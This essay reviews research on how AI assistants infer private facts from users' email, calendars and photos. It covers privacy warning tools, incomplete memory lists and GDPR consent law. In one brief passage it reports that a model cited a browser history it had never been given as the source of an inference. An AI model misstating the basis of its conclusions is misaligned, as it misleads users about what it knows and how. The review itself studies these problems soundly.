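Automation still seems worth pursuing, because the alternative is often a single broad permission or a stream of requests that people approve without reading. A system that handled film preferences and meeting times could leave people with a few decisions that deserve attention. But it would have to choose which decisions to leave to them based on what the data could reveal, as well as how reliably it could predict their answers. The system in this study considered the task, the app and the type of data in each request, but not what else the assistant had already read. Software could track 26 combinations far more easily than a person could. In Alice's case, a system that did so could allow access to her calendar and receipts, then ask before adding her location.

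## Which ways of telling people about inference have been tested

A better permission screen could have warned Alice what her calendar, receipts and location would reveal together. Hardly anyone seems to have tested such a notice. Researchers have tested other designs, which appear while a person is typing, before an assistant gets access to data, or afterwards. Most deal with explicit details such as names and addresses, which software can detect more easily than indirect clues.

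The tests also measure different things. People can become aware of a risk without understanding it, or promise to be careful without changing what they share. For some tools, researchers have measured only how well the software works.

### Warnings that appear while people type

A just-in-time notice appears when someone is about to share something, so it avoids the poor timing of privacy policies. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo built an imitation of ChatGPT with such a notice for *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026). If a user tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, physical address, social security number or date of birth, a panel opened beside the chat. It listed these details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or, for addresses and dates of birth, make them more general. It also had shortcuts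 to the settings for memory and model training. Users could ignore the panel and send the message.

Ten computer science students used the chatbot in two sessions, one to four days apart, for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. They did not know that the study was about privacy. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody disguised a detail or looked for the privacy settings. In the second session, eight of the ten used the panel to disguise at least some of the details it flagged, and five used one of the privacy settings.

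The researchers varied the order of the tasks but not of the two chatbots, so everyone had the panel in the second session and its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. Practice alone probably doesn't explain much of the change, since people have no obvious reason to start removing social security numbers the second time they use a chatbot. The panel also made the purpose of the study fairly easy to guess, which may be a bigger problem. The personal details were made up, so the students had nothing at stake.

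The researchers had set the panel not to flag health and financial details, to see whether participants would protect these themselves, and only one did. Four others noticed details such as a bank account number, or realised that the panel might have missed something, but did nothing about it, even though a note in the panel warned that its list might be incomplete. A panel like this could flag the name of Alice's manager and leave her thinking that the rest of her sick-leave email reveals nothing.

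In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers report what these students wrote about privacy at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second. Three of the ten students mentioned disguising individual details as a way to protect themselves before the study, and all ten did afterwards. The number who mentioned leaving out sensitive information fell from ten to four. The students had evidently learned the panel's methods, but leaving out a clue does more to prevent an inference than replacing a name does. The six who no longer mentioned leaving things out may have known that they could, since people answer an open question with only what they think of at the time.

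Few of the answers were about inference. Before the study, one student called chatbot conversations a potential "goldmine for behavioral analysis". Afterwards, another wrote that the information a chatbot collects could lead to better-targeted advertising or government surveillance.

### Tools that remove personal details

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, studied how people used the browser extension of the same name, which did little to prevent inferences in the *Beyond PII* tests. The extension replaces personal details in a user's message to ChatGPT, then restores the originals in the reply on the user's screen so they don't have to edit it.

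Twelve ChatGPT users tried two versions of a privacy tool on an invented message and one of their own. One version used a small model that can run on a home computer, and the other used GPT-4o. In attempts that produced a satisfactory reply, people removed an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the small one. But their ratings of how well the two versions protected them did not differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to show that the versions felt equally protective, but people may find it hard to tell how much a privacy tool has missed.

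Participants removed 1.3 details per attempt from their own messages, compared with 30 from an invented message containing a table of data. Many had chosen messages with little personal information because the researchers were recording the session. The study compared two versions of Rescriber and had no group without it, so it does not show how many details people would have removed on their own.

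Zhou and colleagues focused on leaks and on what companies do with messages, and treated inference of sensitive attributes as a separate threat. Some participants thought about inference anyway. One said that details such as height and weight, "all taken together", painted a different picture.

*Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that replaces identifying details in a message and uses a small model on the user's computer to check whether the message touches on a sensitive topic, such as medicine or law. If it does, the extension warns the user before the message is sent. The researchers give the example of someone who feels "dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week" but never mentions pregnancy. A warning about this message would alert the user to something that can be inferred from it.

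In tests on 4,000 artificial prompts, Casper identified personal details with 98.5% accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9%, but these figures don't show whether a warning would change what anyone sends. To reduce errors by its small model, Casper gives it only the nouns in a message. In the pregnancy example, those would be "morning" and "week", so the warning might never appear.

CLEAR explains the risk of sharing sensitive information instead of removing it. It detects such information in a message, summarises the relevant parts of the company's privacy policy and uses a language model to describe what could go wrong. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *CLEAR* that the tool improved users' understanding of data practices and privacy risks. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that the studies of CLEAR, Rescriber and Casper did not systematically check what people remembered later.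 CLEAR's policy summary also can't include inferences that the policy leaves out, although its description of the risks could mention them.

### Tools that show people the conclusion

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which tries to predict the memory that ChatGPT would save from a message. It shows the user this prediction and suggests a rewording that would keep sensitive information out of memory. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

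The researchers report that more than 94% of the rewordings avoided tying the sensitive information to the user while preserving what the user wanted to know. Two of the researchers rated 36 rewordings to get this figure, and no users tried the tool. The tool also deals mainly with observations, because most of ChatGPT's memories at the time restated what users had said. The reworded question no longer states that the person smokes cannabis, but a model could still infer it, since many people who ask how to quit something are doing it themselves.

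The MemoAnalyzer tool, from *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a real test of telling people about inference. It is designed to list private information that a model could infer from a user's past messages and memories. Each item's colour shows how sensitive it is, and its transparency shows how confident the model is. Clicking on an item reveals the messages and words behind it, which the user can then change or delete. This addresses a problem many people had in the *Beyond PII* survey, where they knew which attribute to hide but not which words gave it away.

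Over five days, 36 people, mostly young adults, used three versions of a chatbot for tasks related to work, study and everyday life. One had MemoAnalyzer, one imitated ChatGPT's memory and the third had no automatic memory. People edited or deleted stored information more often with MemoAnalyzer than with the ordinary memory list. These changes became more frequent as the days passed, then levelled off. Managing privacy took an average of about 30 seconds with MemoAnalyzer and 24 with the ordinary list. Of the 36 people, 29 said the notices had made them more aware of privacy, and 24 said they understood better what private information was.

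The researchers then had three models infer private information from the messages and memories of 25 participants. All three inferred less from the MemoAnalyzer histories. The paper reports reductions of 22.3% and 4.6% but doesn't make clear what each figure refers to. The published test values correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for the two larger models and 0.08 for the smallest, but the paper reports them as below 0.01 and below 0.05. The evidence for the two larger models is reasonable but weaker than the paper reports, and the result for the smallest could easily be due to chance.

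Participants had also disguised their private details for ethical reasons before typing them, so the models were partly inferring things about invented people. The researchers controlled the stored history, so an edit replaced the original message. With a commercial assistant, the company would already have received the original, and a browser extension could not guarantee that it was deleted.

In 2025, *Beyond PII* called for studies in which people install a browser plug-in that warns them about inferences during their ordinary chats. Such a study could show whether people keep reading the warnings after the first few days.

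### Notices that appear before people grant access

Short labels are the best-known alternative to long privacy policies. For *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Kelley and colleagues compared full policies with standardised tables resembling food nutrition labels. In an online study of 764 people, the standardised formats helped readers find information faster and more accurately. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh put a short list of privacy facts on the page where people choose an app. The list led participants to prefer apps that asked for fewer permissions, though they were choosing for a study and not for their own phones.

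Privacy labels have worked less well in real app stores. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and in January 2021 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked a selection of Apple's and reported that many were false. *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) reports interviews with 24 iPhone users, who found the structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar. Even an accurate label mainly lists what types of data an app collects and why. Alice could learn from one that an assistant collects her emails, but not what they might reveal about her health.

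A chatbot can also explain a privacy policy. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) describes one that guides people through a website's policy so they don't have to think of questions. In a study of 100 people, those who used it scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension, compared with 1.8 for those who didn't. This is a large improvement, but only in understanding what the policy covers.

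In a survey of 772 smartphone users, Tan and colleagues (2014) found that people were more likely to approve a permission request that came with an explanation (*The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior*). An explanation may help people make a better decision, but more approvals are not evidence that it did. Developers' explanations also tend to give only one side.

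### Inference previews

An inference preview would show people examples of conclusions that a system could draw from their data before they grant access. Researchers have proposed related warnings, but nobody seems to have tested a preview as a consent screen for an AI assistant. In the phone study by Radway and colleagues, people became less comfortable with sharing after they saw inferences from their own data, but they had already given the app access by then.

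The simplest preview would use the same examples for everyone, such as "a calendar can reveal an illness, a religion or a search for a new job". It would need no personal data, but people might assume that the examples didn't apply to them. A personal preview would be more convincing, but software would have to read the person's data and draw sensitive conclusions before the person had agreed to this, which is the decision the preview is meant to inform.

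Running the preview on the person's own device would reduce this problem. Rescriber's small model shows that something similar is feasible, though it detected fewer details than GPT-4o. Monteiro and colleagues warn that techniques like theirs for showing people inferences could also be used for surveillance or profiling, so the device would need to delete the preview if the person declined.

Whoever chooses the examples has a lot of influence over how people respond. People in the phone study saw especially sensitive inferences, which probably made them more cautious than a random selection would have. A company that wants people to connect their email has a reason to show them bland inferences instead, such as their favourite airline. Bland examples could do more harm than none if people took them as the limit of what the system could infer.

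Researchers could test whether previews help people understand inference by randomly showing each person an ordinary permission request, a preview with general examples of what the system could infer, or a preview based on their own data. They would then record who grants access and ask everyone to predict what else the system could infer. The predictions are needed because a frightening preview could make people refuse access without improving their understanding.

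### Lists of what an assistant remembers

A memory list shows some of the data an assistant has kept. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how complete these lists are. In June and July 2026, they set up accounts for two invented people, each with 83 personal attributes, and mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations with five assistants. They chose unusual details so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

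They then looked at the memory list, asked general questions such as what the assistant remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed when the assistants could use saved memory but not past chats. The last column comes from adding the gaps the researchers report.

| Assistant | Memory list | General question | Specific questions |
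|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika (a companion app) | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, the lists showed about 21% of the attributes and specific questions showed about 42%, so the lists left out half of what the assistants could recall. Jarin and colleagues describe the lists as revealing around 20% less, which understates the gap because the difference is 21 percentage points. Claude's list was the exception and showed as many attributes as specific questions did.

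The invented people had stated these facts, and the researchers did not test whether the lists included inferences. A list that omits stated facts probably omits some inferences too.

Deleting everything did not always remove the personal details, so an empty memory list is weak evidence that they are gone. When the researchers asked about each attribute again, ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini 0%. In a second set of accounts, where the personal details appeared in pasted text that included words such as "remember", Gemini's rate was 7.9% and Copilot's was 1.9%. A few correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but ChatGPT also recalled that one user had ulcerative colitis, which it is unlikely to have guessed.

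People can edit some memory lists and advertising profiles, which helps them correct mistakes but can also require them to reveal more. For example, if Alice changes "may have a chronic illness" to "had flu last week", she replaces a guess about her health with a fact. Deleting the guess would avoid this, unless the assistant made the same guess again from the same chats.

People also have to find these pages, and most of the Facebook users in Pew's survey had not known that theirs existed.

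### Explanations of why an advertisement appeared

People see an explanation next to an ad without having to look for it. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) studied how such explanations affect people's response to the ad. People found it less acceptable for a company to use information it had inferred about them than information they had stated themselves. They also disliked a company using information from outside the website where the ad appeared. Revealing either practice made ads less effective, because people's concern about privacy increased relative to their interest in personalised ads.

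The ad worked better when people trusted the platform and the explanation revealed a practice they found acceptable. This gives companies a commercial reason to explain the uses of data that people like and not mention inference. It also suggests that people take in a short statement about inference when it concerns something they are looking at. However, the researchers measured how well ads worked, not whether people understood what else the company could infer.

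### Asking the assistant what it has inferred

People can also ask a chatbot what it has figured out about them, as The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) recommends for ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers can be revealing, but the headline overstates what they show.

When Alice asks ChatGPT what it has inferred about her, the system selects some of her stored memories and past chats and adds them to her question. The model then writes a reply using this material and its general knowledge. It does not look up a complete list of its earlier conclusions, and there may be no such list. It may conclude only while answering that Alice is probably a junior employee, and it may leave out her fever because the system did not select a stored note about it. She could get a different answer if she asked again tomorrow.

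Such an answer can omit much of what the assistant has stored. In Jarin and colleagues' results, Claude's responses to general questions revealed only 6.0% of the attributes, although its memory list contained 25.3%. A model can also give a false source for a conclusion, as one did in the phone study when it cited a browser history it had not been given.

Jarin and colleagues relied on the assistants' answers too, but they had planted the facts and knew what to ask for. A user can check a fact the same way, by asking for something specific that they once told the assistant. That doesn't work for an inference. If Alice asks whether she has a chronic illness and ChatGPT says she might, she can't tell whether it had already stored that idea or made it up when she asked.

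The answer is more useful as a sample of what the assistant could infer, which makes it an informal inference preview. But the user sees it only after the assistant has the data. Asking also adds the conclusions to the chat, where the assistant may later find them and treat them as facts about the user.

### Why the content of a notice matters

The best recent experiment on what a notice should disclose is about persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups and had them talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The first group saw no notice, and the second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide this aim.

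| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Disclosing the aim and instructions halved the effect of the conversation. People in that group were also more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they mentally argued back more.

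A permission screen saying that an assistant will read someone's email resembles the AI label, because the person has just asked to connect it and already knows this. An example of what the email reveals would be more likely to tell them something new. The comparison is limited because the third notice contained an instruction to conceal the chatbot's purpose, which would put most people on their guard. The experiment could not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of disclosing the aim. The effect might also fade as people got used to such notices, and the same could happen with warnings about inference.

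### When a sense of control leads people to share more

Controls can backfire even when they work as intended. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) asked people sensitive questions and varied how much control they had over the publication of their answers. People who felt more in control were more willing to answer. They could end up more exposed as a result, because control over publication doesn't determine who will later see the answers or what those readers will do with them.

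Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with an AI assistant, but the study of the privacy panel includes two cases that fit their findings. One student stopped using the panel to disguise details after he opted out of model training and turned off memory. Another was happy to leave model training on because he had already removed most of the important information. Both decisions may be sensible if training is the main worry, but the chatbot could still infer things from the rest of the message, and both students may have felt safer than they were. In the MemoAnalyzer study, 19 of the 36 participants said they came to trust the tool more, which could lead some of them to share more over a longer period.

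A test of any privacy control should therefore measure how much people reveal in total, including what a model can infer, as well as how often they use the control.

### What each kind of notice has changed

The table covers notices about people's data. Awareness means noticing that a message or data source could reveal something, and understanding means being able to explain or predict what happens to data. A dash means that no result described here addresses that outcome. The row on phone data comes from the study by Radway and colleagues.

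| Design | Shows inferences? | Awareness | Understanding | Stated intention | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy panel | No | Seven of ten said they thought more about privacy | All ten named ways to disguise details, up from three | Some said they would be more careful | Eight of ten disguised flagged details; one protected others |
| Rescriber | No | Some noticed details they had overlooked | – | Most wanted to use it | People removed details in a supervised test with no comparison group |
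| CLEAR | Describes risks | – | Improved, according to its developers | – | – |
| Casper | Warns about topics | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution Shield | Predicts memories | – | – | – | – |
| MemoAnalyzer | Yes | 29 of 36 said it helped | 24 of 36 said they understood private information better | – | More edits, and models could infer somewhat less |
| Privacy labels | No | – | People found information faster and more accurately | People chose apps with fewer permissions in a study | – |
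| Chatbot that explains policies | No | – | 2.6 out of 3, compared with 1.8 | – | – |
| Reasons in permission requests | No | – | – | More people said they would approve | – |
| Inference preview before access | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Inferences from people's own phone data | Yes | Some said they better understood what others could infer | – | Comfort with sharing fell, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions | Not measured |
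| Memory lists | Sometimes | Some people were surprised by an entry | – | Some said they would share less | – |
| Explanations of ads | Sometimes | – | – | Ads were less effective when they revealed inference | – |

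## Whether consent to a multi-source assistant can be informed

Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic" because consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Solove quotes her in *Murky Consent* (2024) and objects that privacy law gives companies this power when people have barely agreed to anything. When Alice connects her email, calendar and photos to an assistant, she clearly agrees that it may read them. It is less clear whether she agrees to what it concludes from them, because she hasn't seen any of those conclusions yet.

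### What makes consent valid

The standard ethical account of informed consent comes from medicine and research. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe it as an intentional authorisation by someone who substantially understands what they are authorising and is substantially free from control by others. They treat understanding as a matter of degree, so a patient does not need to know everything her surgeon knows.

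The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets similar conditions. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that the person must express it by a statement or a clear action, and that silence or a pre-ticked box is not enough. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Article 9 prohibits companies from using especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for one or more specified purposes.

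The legal minimum for "informed" is fairly low. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), companies should tell people who is using their data, which types of data are used and for what purpose, that they can withdraw consent, and, where relevant, whether the company makes automated decisions. A company could tell Alice all of this without mentioning anything its assistant might infer about her. Solove calls such information rudimentary because people most need to know how likely the processing is to harm them.

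### When a company can do without consent

Pressing "Connect" is consent in the everyday sense but not necessarily under the GDPR. Article 6 lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 1 August 2022, C-184/20, Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* notes that the list is exhaustive. Two grounds besides consent suit an assistant. A company may use data it needs to perform a contract with the person, or data it needs for a legitimate interest of its own that the person's interests do not outweigh.

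If Alice asks when she is free next week, the company can argue that it has to read her calendar to provide the service she signed up for. It might rely on legitimate interests to detect fraud or improve the product. Neither use would require her consent, so Article 7 would not apply. She could object to the uses based on legitimate interests, but her main remedy for those based on the contract would be to stop using the service.

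In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the contract ground covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to what the contract promises, and it doubted that a social network has to personalise content to provide its service. Reading a calendar to find a free afternoon passes this test easily. Keeping a general profile of Alice in case it improves later answers might not, although a company that sells its assistant as a personal one could argue that the profile is the service.

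Neither of these grounds lifts the prohibition on using sensitive data. A company needs a legal basis under both Article 6 and Article 9, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Most of the exceptions in Article 9 concern matters such as medical care, legal claims and public health, so explicit consent is the obvious one for a general-purpose assistant. Whether the company needs that consent depends largely on whether an ordinary inbox counts as sensitive data.

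### How the EU's Court of Justice treats inferred sensitive data

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Case C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing the partner's name from an official's declaration of interests amounts to processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner. The state's ethics commission published the declarations online and penalised one head for not filing. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, it is enough that someone could reach the sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

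That is close to a definition of inference, and the Court has since applied it elsewhere. In October 2024 it ruled that customers' orders from Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying it for someone else. Brooks emphasises in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* that the ruling applies even if the seller did not intend to process health data. OpenAI's promise to American users covers only processing "for the purpose of inferring characteristics", but in Europe a company can't escape Article 9 by showing that it had another purpose. In the Meta case, the Court had also held that if a company collects mixed data as a block and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition, and an inbox looks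 a lot like such a block.

The latest ruling is somewhat more cautious. Four athletes objected when Austria's anti-doping bodies published their names and bans online. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), issued on 14 July, the Court held that news of a ban is not in principle health data, and that the name of the banned substance found in an athlete's body generally isn't either. But the name of the substance can become health data when "combined with other information" about the athlete, for example if the athlete takes it for a particular medical condition. The Court left the Austrian court to check whether that was the case here.

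The rulings' emphasis on combining data applies well to a multi-source assistant. In the earlier made-up example, location data alone put the chance that Alice was having chemotherapy at 4.8%, while all three sources together put it at 67%. Three harmless records could count as health data once an assistant holds all of them. But the rulings set no minimum probability for a deduction. If 4.8% were enough, nearly every mailbox in Europe would count as health data, and the category would lose its purpose. None of these cases was about an AI assistant, and two concerned publication on the open internet, where strangers could see the result.

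The European Commission proposed a set of amendments to the GDPR, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states want to keep the present definition of personal data but allow sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would presume a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it uses personal data "in the context of AI", so the company would not need anyone's consent.

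noyb is a determined opponent of the change, and the member states' text keeps people's right to object. A legitimate interest would also not lift the prohibition in Article 9 by itself. Still, if the wording survives, companies would have less reason to ask for consent to ordinary inferences. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

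### What Alice agrees to

Suppose a company asks Alice, who lives in Dublin, for her explicit consent to use her email, calendar and photos "to give you more personal help", and she presses "Agree".

Alice understands the access well enough. She knows which company is asking, which sources it will read and what she gets in return. But nobody has told her that the three sources together could reveal her health, her income or the state of her marriage, and she probably doesn't realize it. People in the *Beyond PII* survey missed about half of the possible inferences in very short comments, and Alice would have to judge years of messages and pictures at once.

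Valid consent must be specific, but "more personal help" could cover rewording an email, suggesting a diet or hinting that Alice should look for another job. The European Commission's *When is consent valid* gives the example of someone who consents to the use of their data for entering a competition and nothing else. An assistant is useful largely because it can do things nobody thought of beforehand, so a narrow purpose would make it much less useful and a broad one is hardly specific. The company could ask separately about answering her questions, offering unprompted suggestions, training models and choosing advertisements. Alice might accept only the first of these. Her consent would then be specific about how her data is used, but not about what the assistant may conclude from it.

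The European Commission also describes a film service that asks for customers' political beliefs or sexual orientation. Customers may think they must answer to see the films, which makes this "tied consent", which is not freely given. Google's Gemini raises a similar question, because people who want it to search their inbox must also let Google use their chats to improve its models. Google does not need to improve its models to find a receipt, so a regulator could reasonably object if Google relied on consent to use chats for that purpose. If Google relied on legitimate interests instead, a regulator would need a different objection.

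Alice can withdraw consent by disconnecting her photos in a minute, and the assistant will read no new ones. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, the company's earlier use of her photos stays lawful. The GDPR also lets her ask the company to erase her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it, and that data includes any guesses it has stored about her. But she has to know about a guess to notice that it is still there, and the tests by Jarin and colleagues showed that details can survive deletion.

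### Conclusions that outlive their source

Deletion is especially awkward for a conclusion that rests on several sources. Imagine that a photo, instead of location data, put Alice near the hospital's outpatient building, and that the strength of the clue is the same as before. The assistant combines it with her calendar and receipt and stores a note that she probably has cancer. Alice then disconnects her photos. If the photo made the odds ten times as high, removing it should reverse that:

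odds after withdrawal = stored odds ÷ 10

The chance falls from 67% to 17%, so "probably" is no longer true. A system that leaves the note unchanged continues to use the photo after Alice has withdrawn it. Deleting the note would be simple, but the assistant might then infer a weaker version of it from the remaining sources, which she still allows it to read.

A company could handle this by linking every stored inference to the data behind it and reconsidering the inference whenever one of those sources disappears. Monteiro and colleagues built a research tool that traced inferences back to messages, so such links are feasible. A language model does not record how much each clue contributed to an inference, so in practice the system would have to delete the inference and draw a new one from the remaining data. The links cannot correct an inference that has already gone into a report to Alice's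 manager or that Alice has already acted on.

### Data about other people

Alice's photos show her friends, and her inbox contains their emails. In the phone study by Radway and colleagues, about a third of the inferences were or could have been about someone other than the phone's owner. If Alice's sister emails her about being pregnant, Alice's explicit consent does not count as her sister's. The GDPR exempts what Alice does for purely personal reasons, but the exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant.

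The Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in a case about a Romanian classified adverts website, where someone had posted an advert making sensitive claims about a woman who had no part in it. The Court held that, before publishing a sensitive advert, the website must check whether the person placing it is the person it describes and, if not, whether the person described has explicitly consented. A legal commentary published by Mondaq suggests that this reasoning may also apply to other services that spread or make money from what users provide.

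An assistant that had to do the same for every email could hardly search an inbox. Regulators are unlikely to require this for a search whose results only Alice sees. A more workable rule would let the assistant use the sister's message to answer Alice's question but not add the pregnancy to any profile. Because the sister will never see a consent screen, this rule would protect her better than any such screen could.

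### Inferences that nobody can list in advance

Even the company could not give Alice a complete list, since it doesn't know what she will ask or what will arrive in her inbox. Solove argues that the purpose of data analysis is to find what isn't obvious, so people cannot foresee the result. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and writes that he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

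Better models also make informed consent harder, because they can infer more from data that a person shared years ago. In the *VeilLens* tests, an older Google model located 16% of the street photos to within 500 metres, and a newer one located 40%. At those rates, if both models read someone's photo library, the newer one would locate at least 24 of every 84 photos (29%) that the older one could not locate that closely. The person would not have uploaded anything more or seen a new request.

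A company could argue that the original consent still holds because the data, the purpose and the company haven't changed. This argument may be enough legally, since the GDPR ties consent to purposes and not to what the software can do. It is weaker ethically, because someone who consented when the software could only infer the country from a photo of a street has not obviously consented now that it can identify the street.

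Asking for consent again with every new model would work poorly because companies release models every few months and people would soon stop reading the requests. A company could instead test each new model on artificial accounts and ask again only when it can draw a kind of sensitive conclusion that the last one could not. Consent could also expire after a year or two unless people renew it. Google came close to asking again when it switched off old connections for people who began turning on Personal Intelligence, though it did so because the product had changed.

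### How much a person has to understand

Whether these problems defeat consent depends on what "informed" demands. There are at least three possible standards.

| What Alice would have to understand | Whether she could |
|---|---|
| Which accounts the assistant can read | Yes, and the existing screens tell her |
| What kinds of things it can infer, who may get them and what could follow | Probably, if someone explained it well |
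| Every conclusion it might draw, now or later | No, and neither could the company |

Medicine uses something like the middle standard. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. This happened, and the baby was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court added that bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature does not fulfil this duty.

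Research ethics has a similar test. According to Solove, American rules require researchers to give people the information "that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. The rules also let people give broad consent for scientists to store their tissue samples or records and use them in future studies, including ones nobody has thought of yet, if the scientists describe the general types of research. A patient can therefore donate blood without knowing which genes someone will examine in ten years.

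By these standards, Alice needs to know that her calendar and photos together can reveal an illness, whether the company, its advertisers or her employer might learn of it, and how that could harm her. She does not need a list of every conclusion, so the fact that no one can write a complete one is a weaker argument against consent than it first appears.

But medicine also has protections that assistants lack. A patient usually decides about one procedure, can ask questions, and deals with a doctor who has a professional duty to her. If researchers use a sample under broad consent, an ethics board checks that the new study falls within it. Patients need to understand only the main points because other people are responsible for the rest, whereas nobody has that responsibility when an assistant draws a new conclusion from Alice's inbox.

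### The case for showing people concrete inferences

If the middle standard is right, better consent screens might be enough to meet it. Alice would read that her calendar and email together suggest regular hospital visits, instead of just "Connect your calendar", and would then choose whether to allow such conclusions. She could picture what she was being asked to allow, and she could still easily refuse.

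Some of the strongest support for the view that this consent can be informed comes from critics of consent. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent works best when people face the choice rarely, can easily imagine the harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. Cookie banners meet none of these conditions. Connecting an inbox to an assistant does better, because people do it only occasionally and have a lot to lose, and a good preview would help them imagine the harm.

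The experiments are somewhat encouraging. People in the phone study became more cautious after seeing inferences, and participants in the ChatGPT study distinguished between recipients, so people do have preferences worth asking about. But greater caution doesn't show that people understood what could be inferred, and nobody has tested an inference preview as a consent screen.

Solove doubts that any notice can solve the problem. He cites a study by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, who simplified a privacy notice in several ways and found essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Supporters of previews can answer that the study changed only the form of the notice. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that the content is what matters. A better reason for doubt is that the company seeking the data would choose the examples and would have little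 incentive to include the one about the hospital.

### The case against relying on individuals

Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot give informed consent to the use of their data. They deal with too many companies to manage each one, and they decide about each piece of data separately, although the harm often comes when someone later combines the pieces, as with Alice's calendar, receipt and location. Even a perfectly rational person with plenty of time would struggle with these problems.

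Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) described a related problem in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. A short privacy notice leaves out what matters, but the detail needed to inform people "would overwhelm even savvy users", as Solove quotes them. They also pointed out that refusing consent may not protect the person who refuses. If enough people reveal both their illness and their shopping habits, a company can learn how the two are connected and infer the illness of someone who revealed only their shopping habits. Language models take this further because they have learned such connections from other people's writing before Alice types anything.

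Richards and Hartzog add that much digital consent is unwitting, coerced, or given by people who cannot validly agree, such as young children. The evidence about assistants best supports the concern about unwitting consent, since people in the *Beyond PII* survey missed many inferences and nearly everyone in Wu and colleagues' permission study shared unnecessary data.

Defenders of consent can fairly reply that these people had received almost no useful information, so their mistakes count against existing notices rather than consent itself. Solove's trap may also be easier to escape than he suggests. The standardised tables that Kelley and colleagues tested helped readers find information, so format can matter at least for that. But whatever future experiments find, the critics are right that a better notice would not help Alice's sister or cover inferences by models that do not yet exist.

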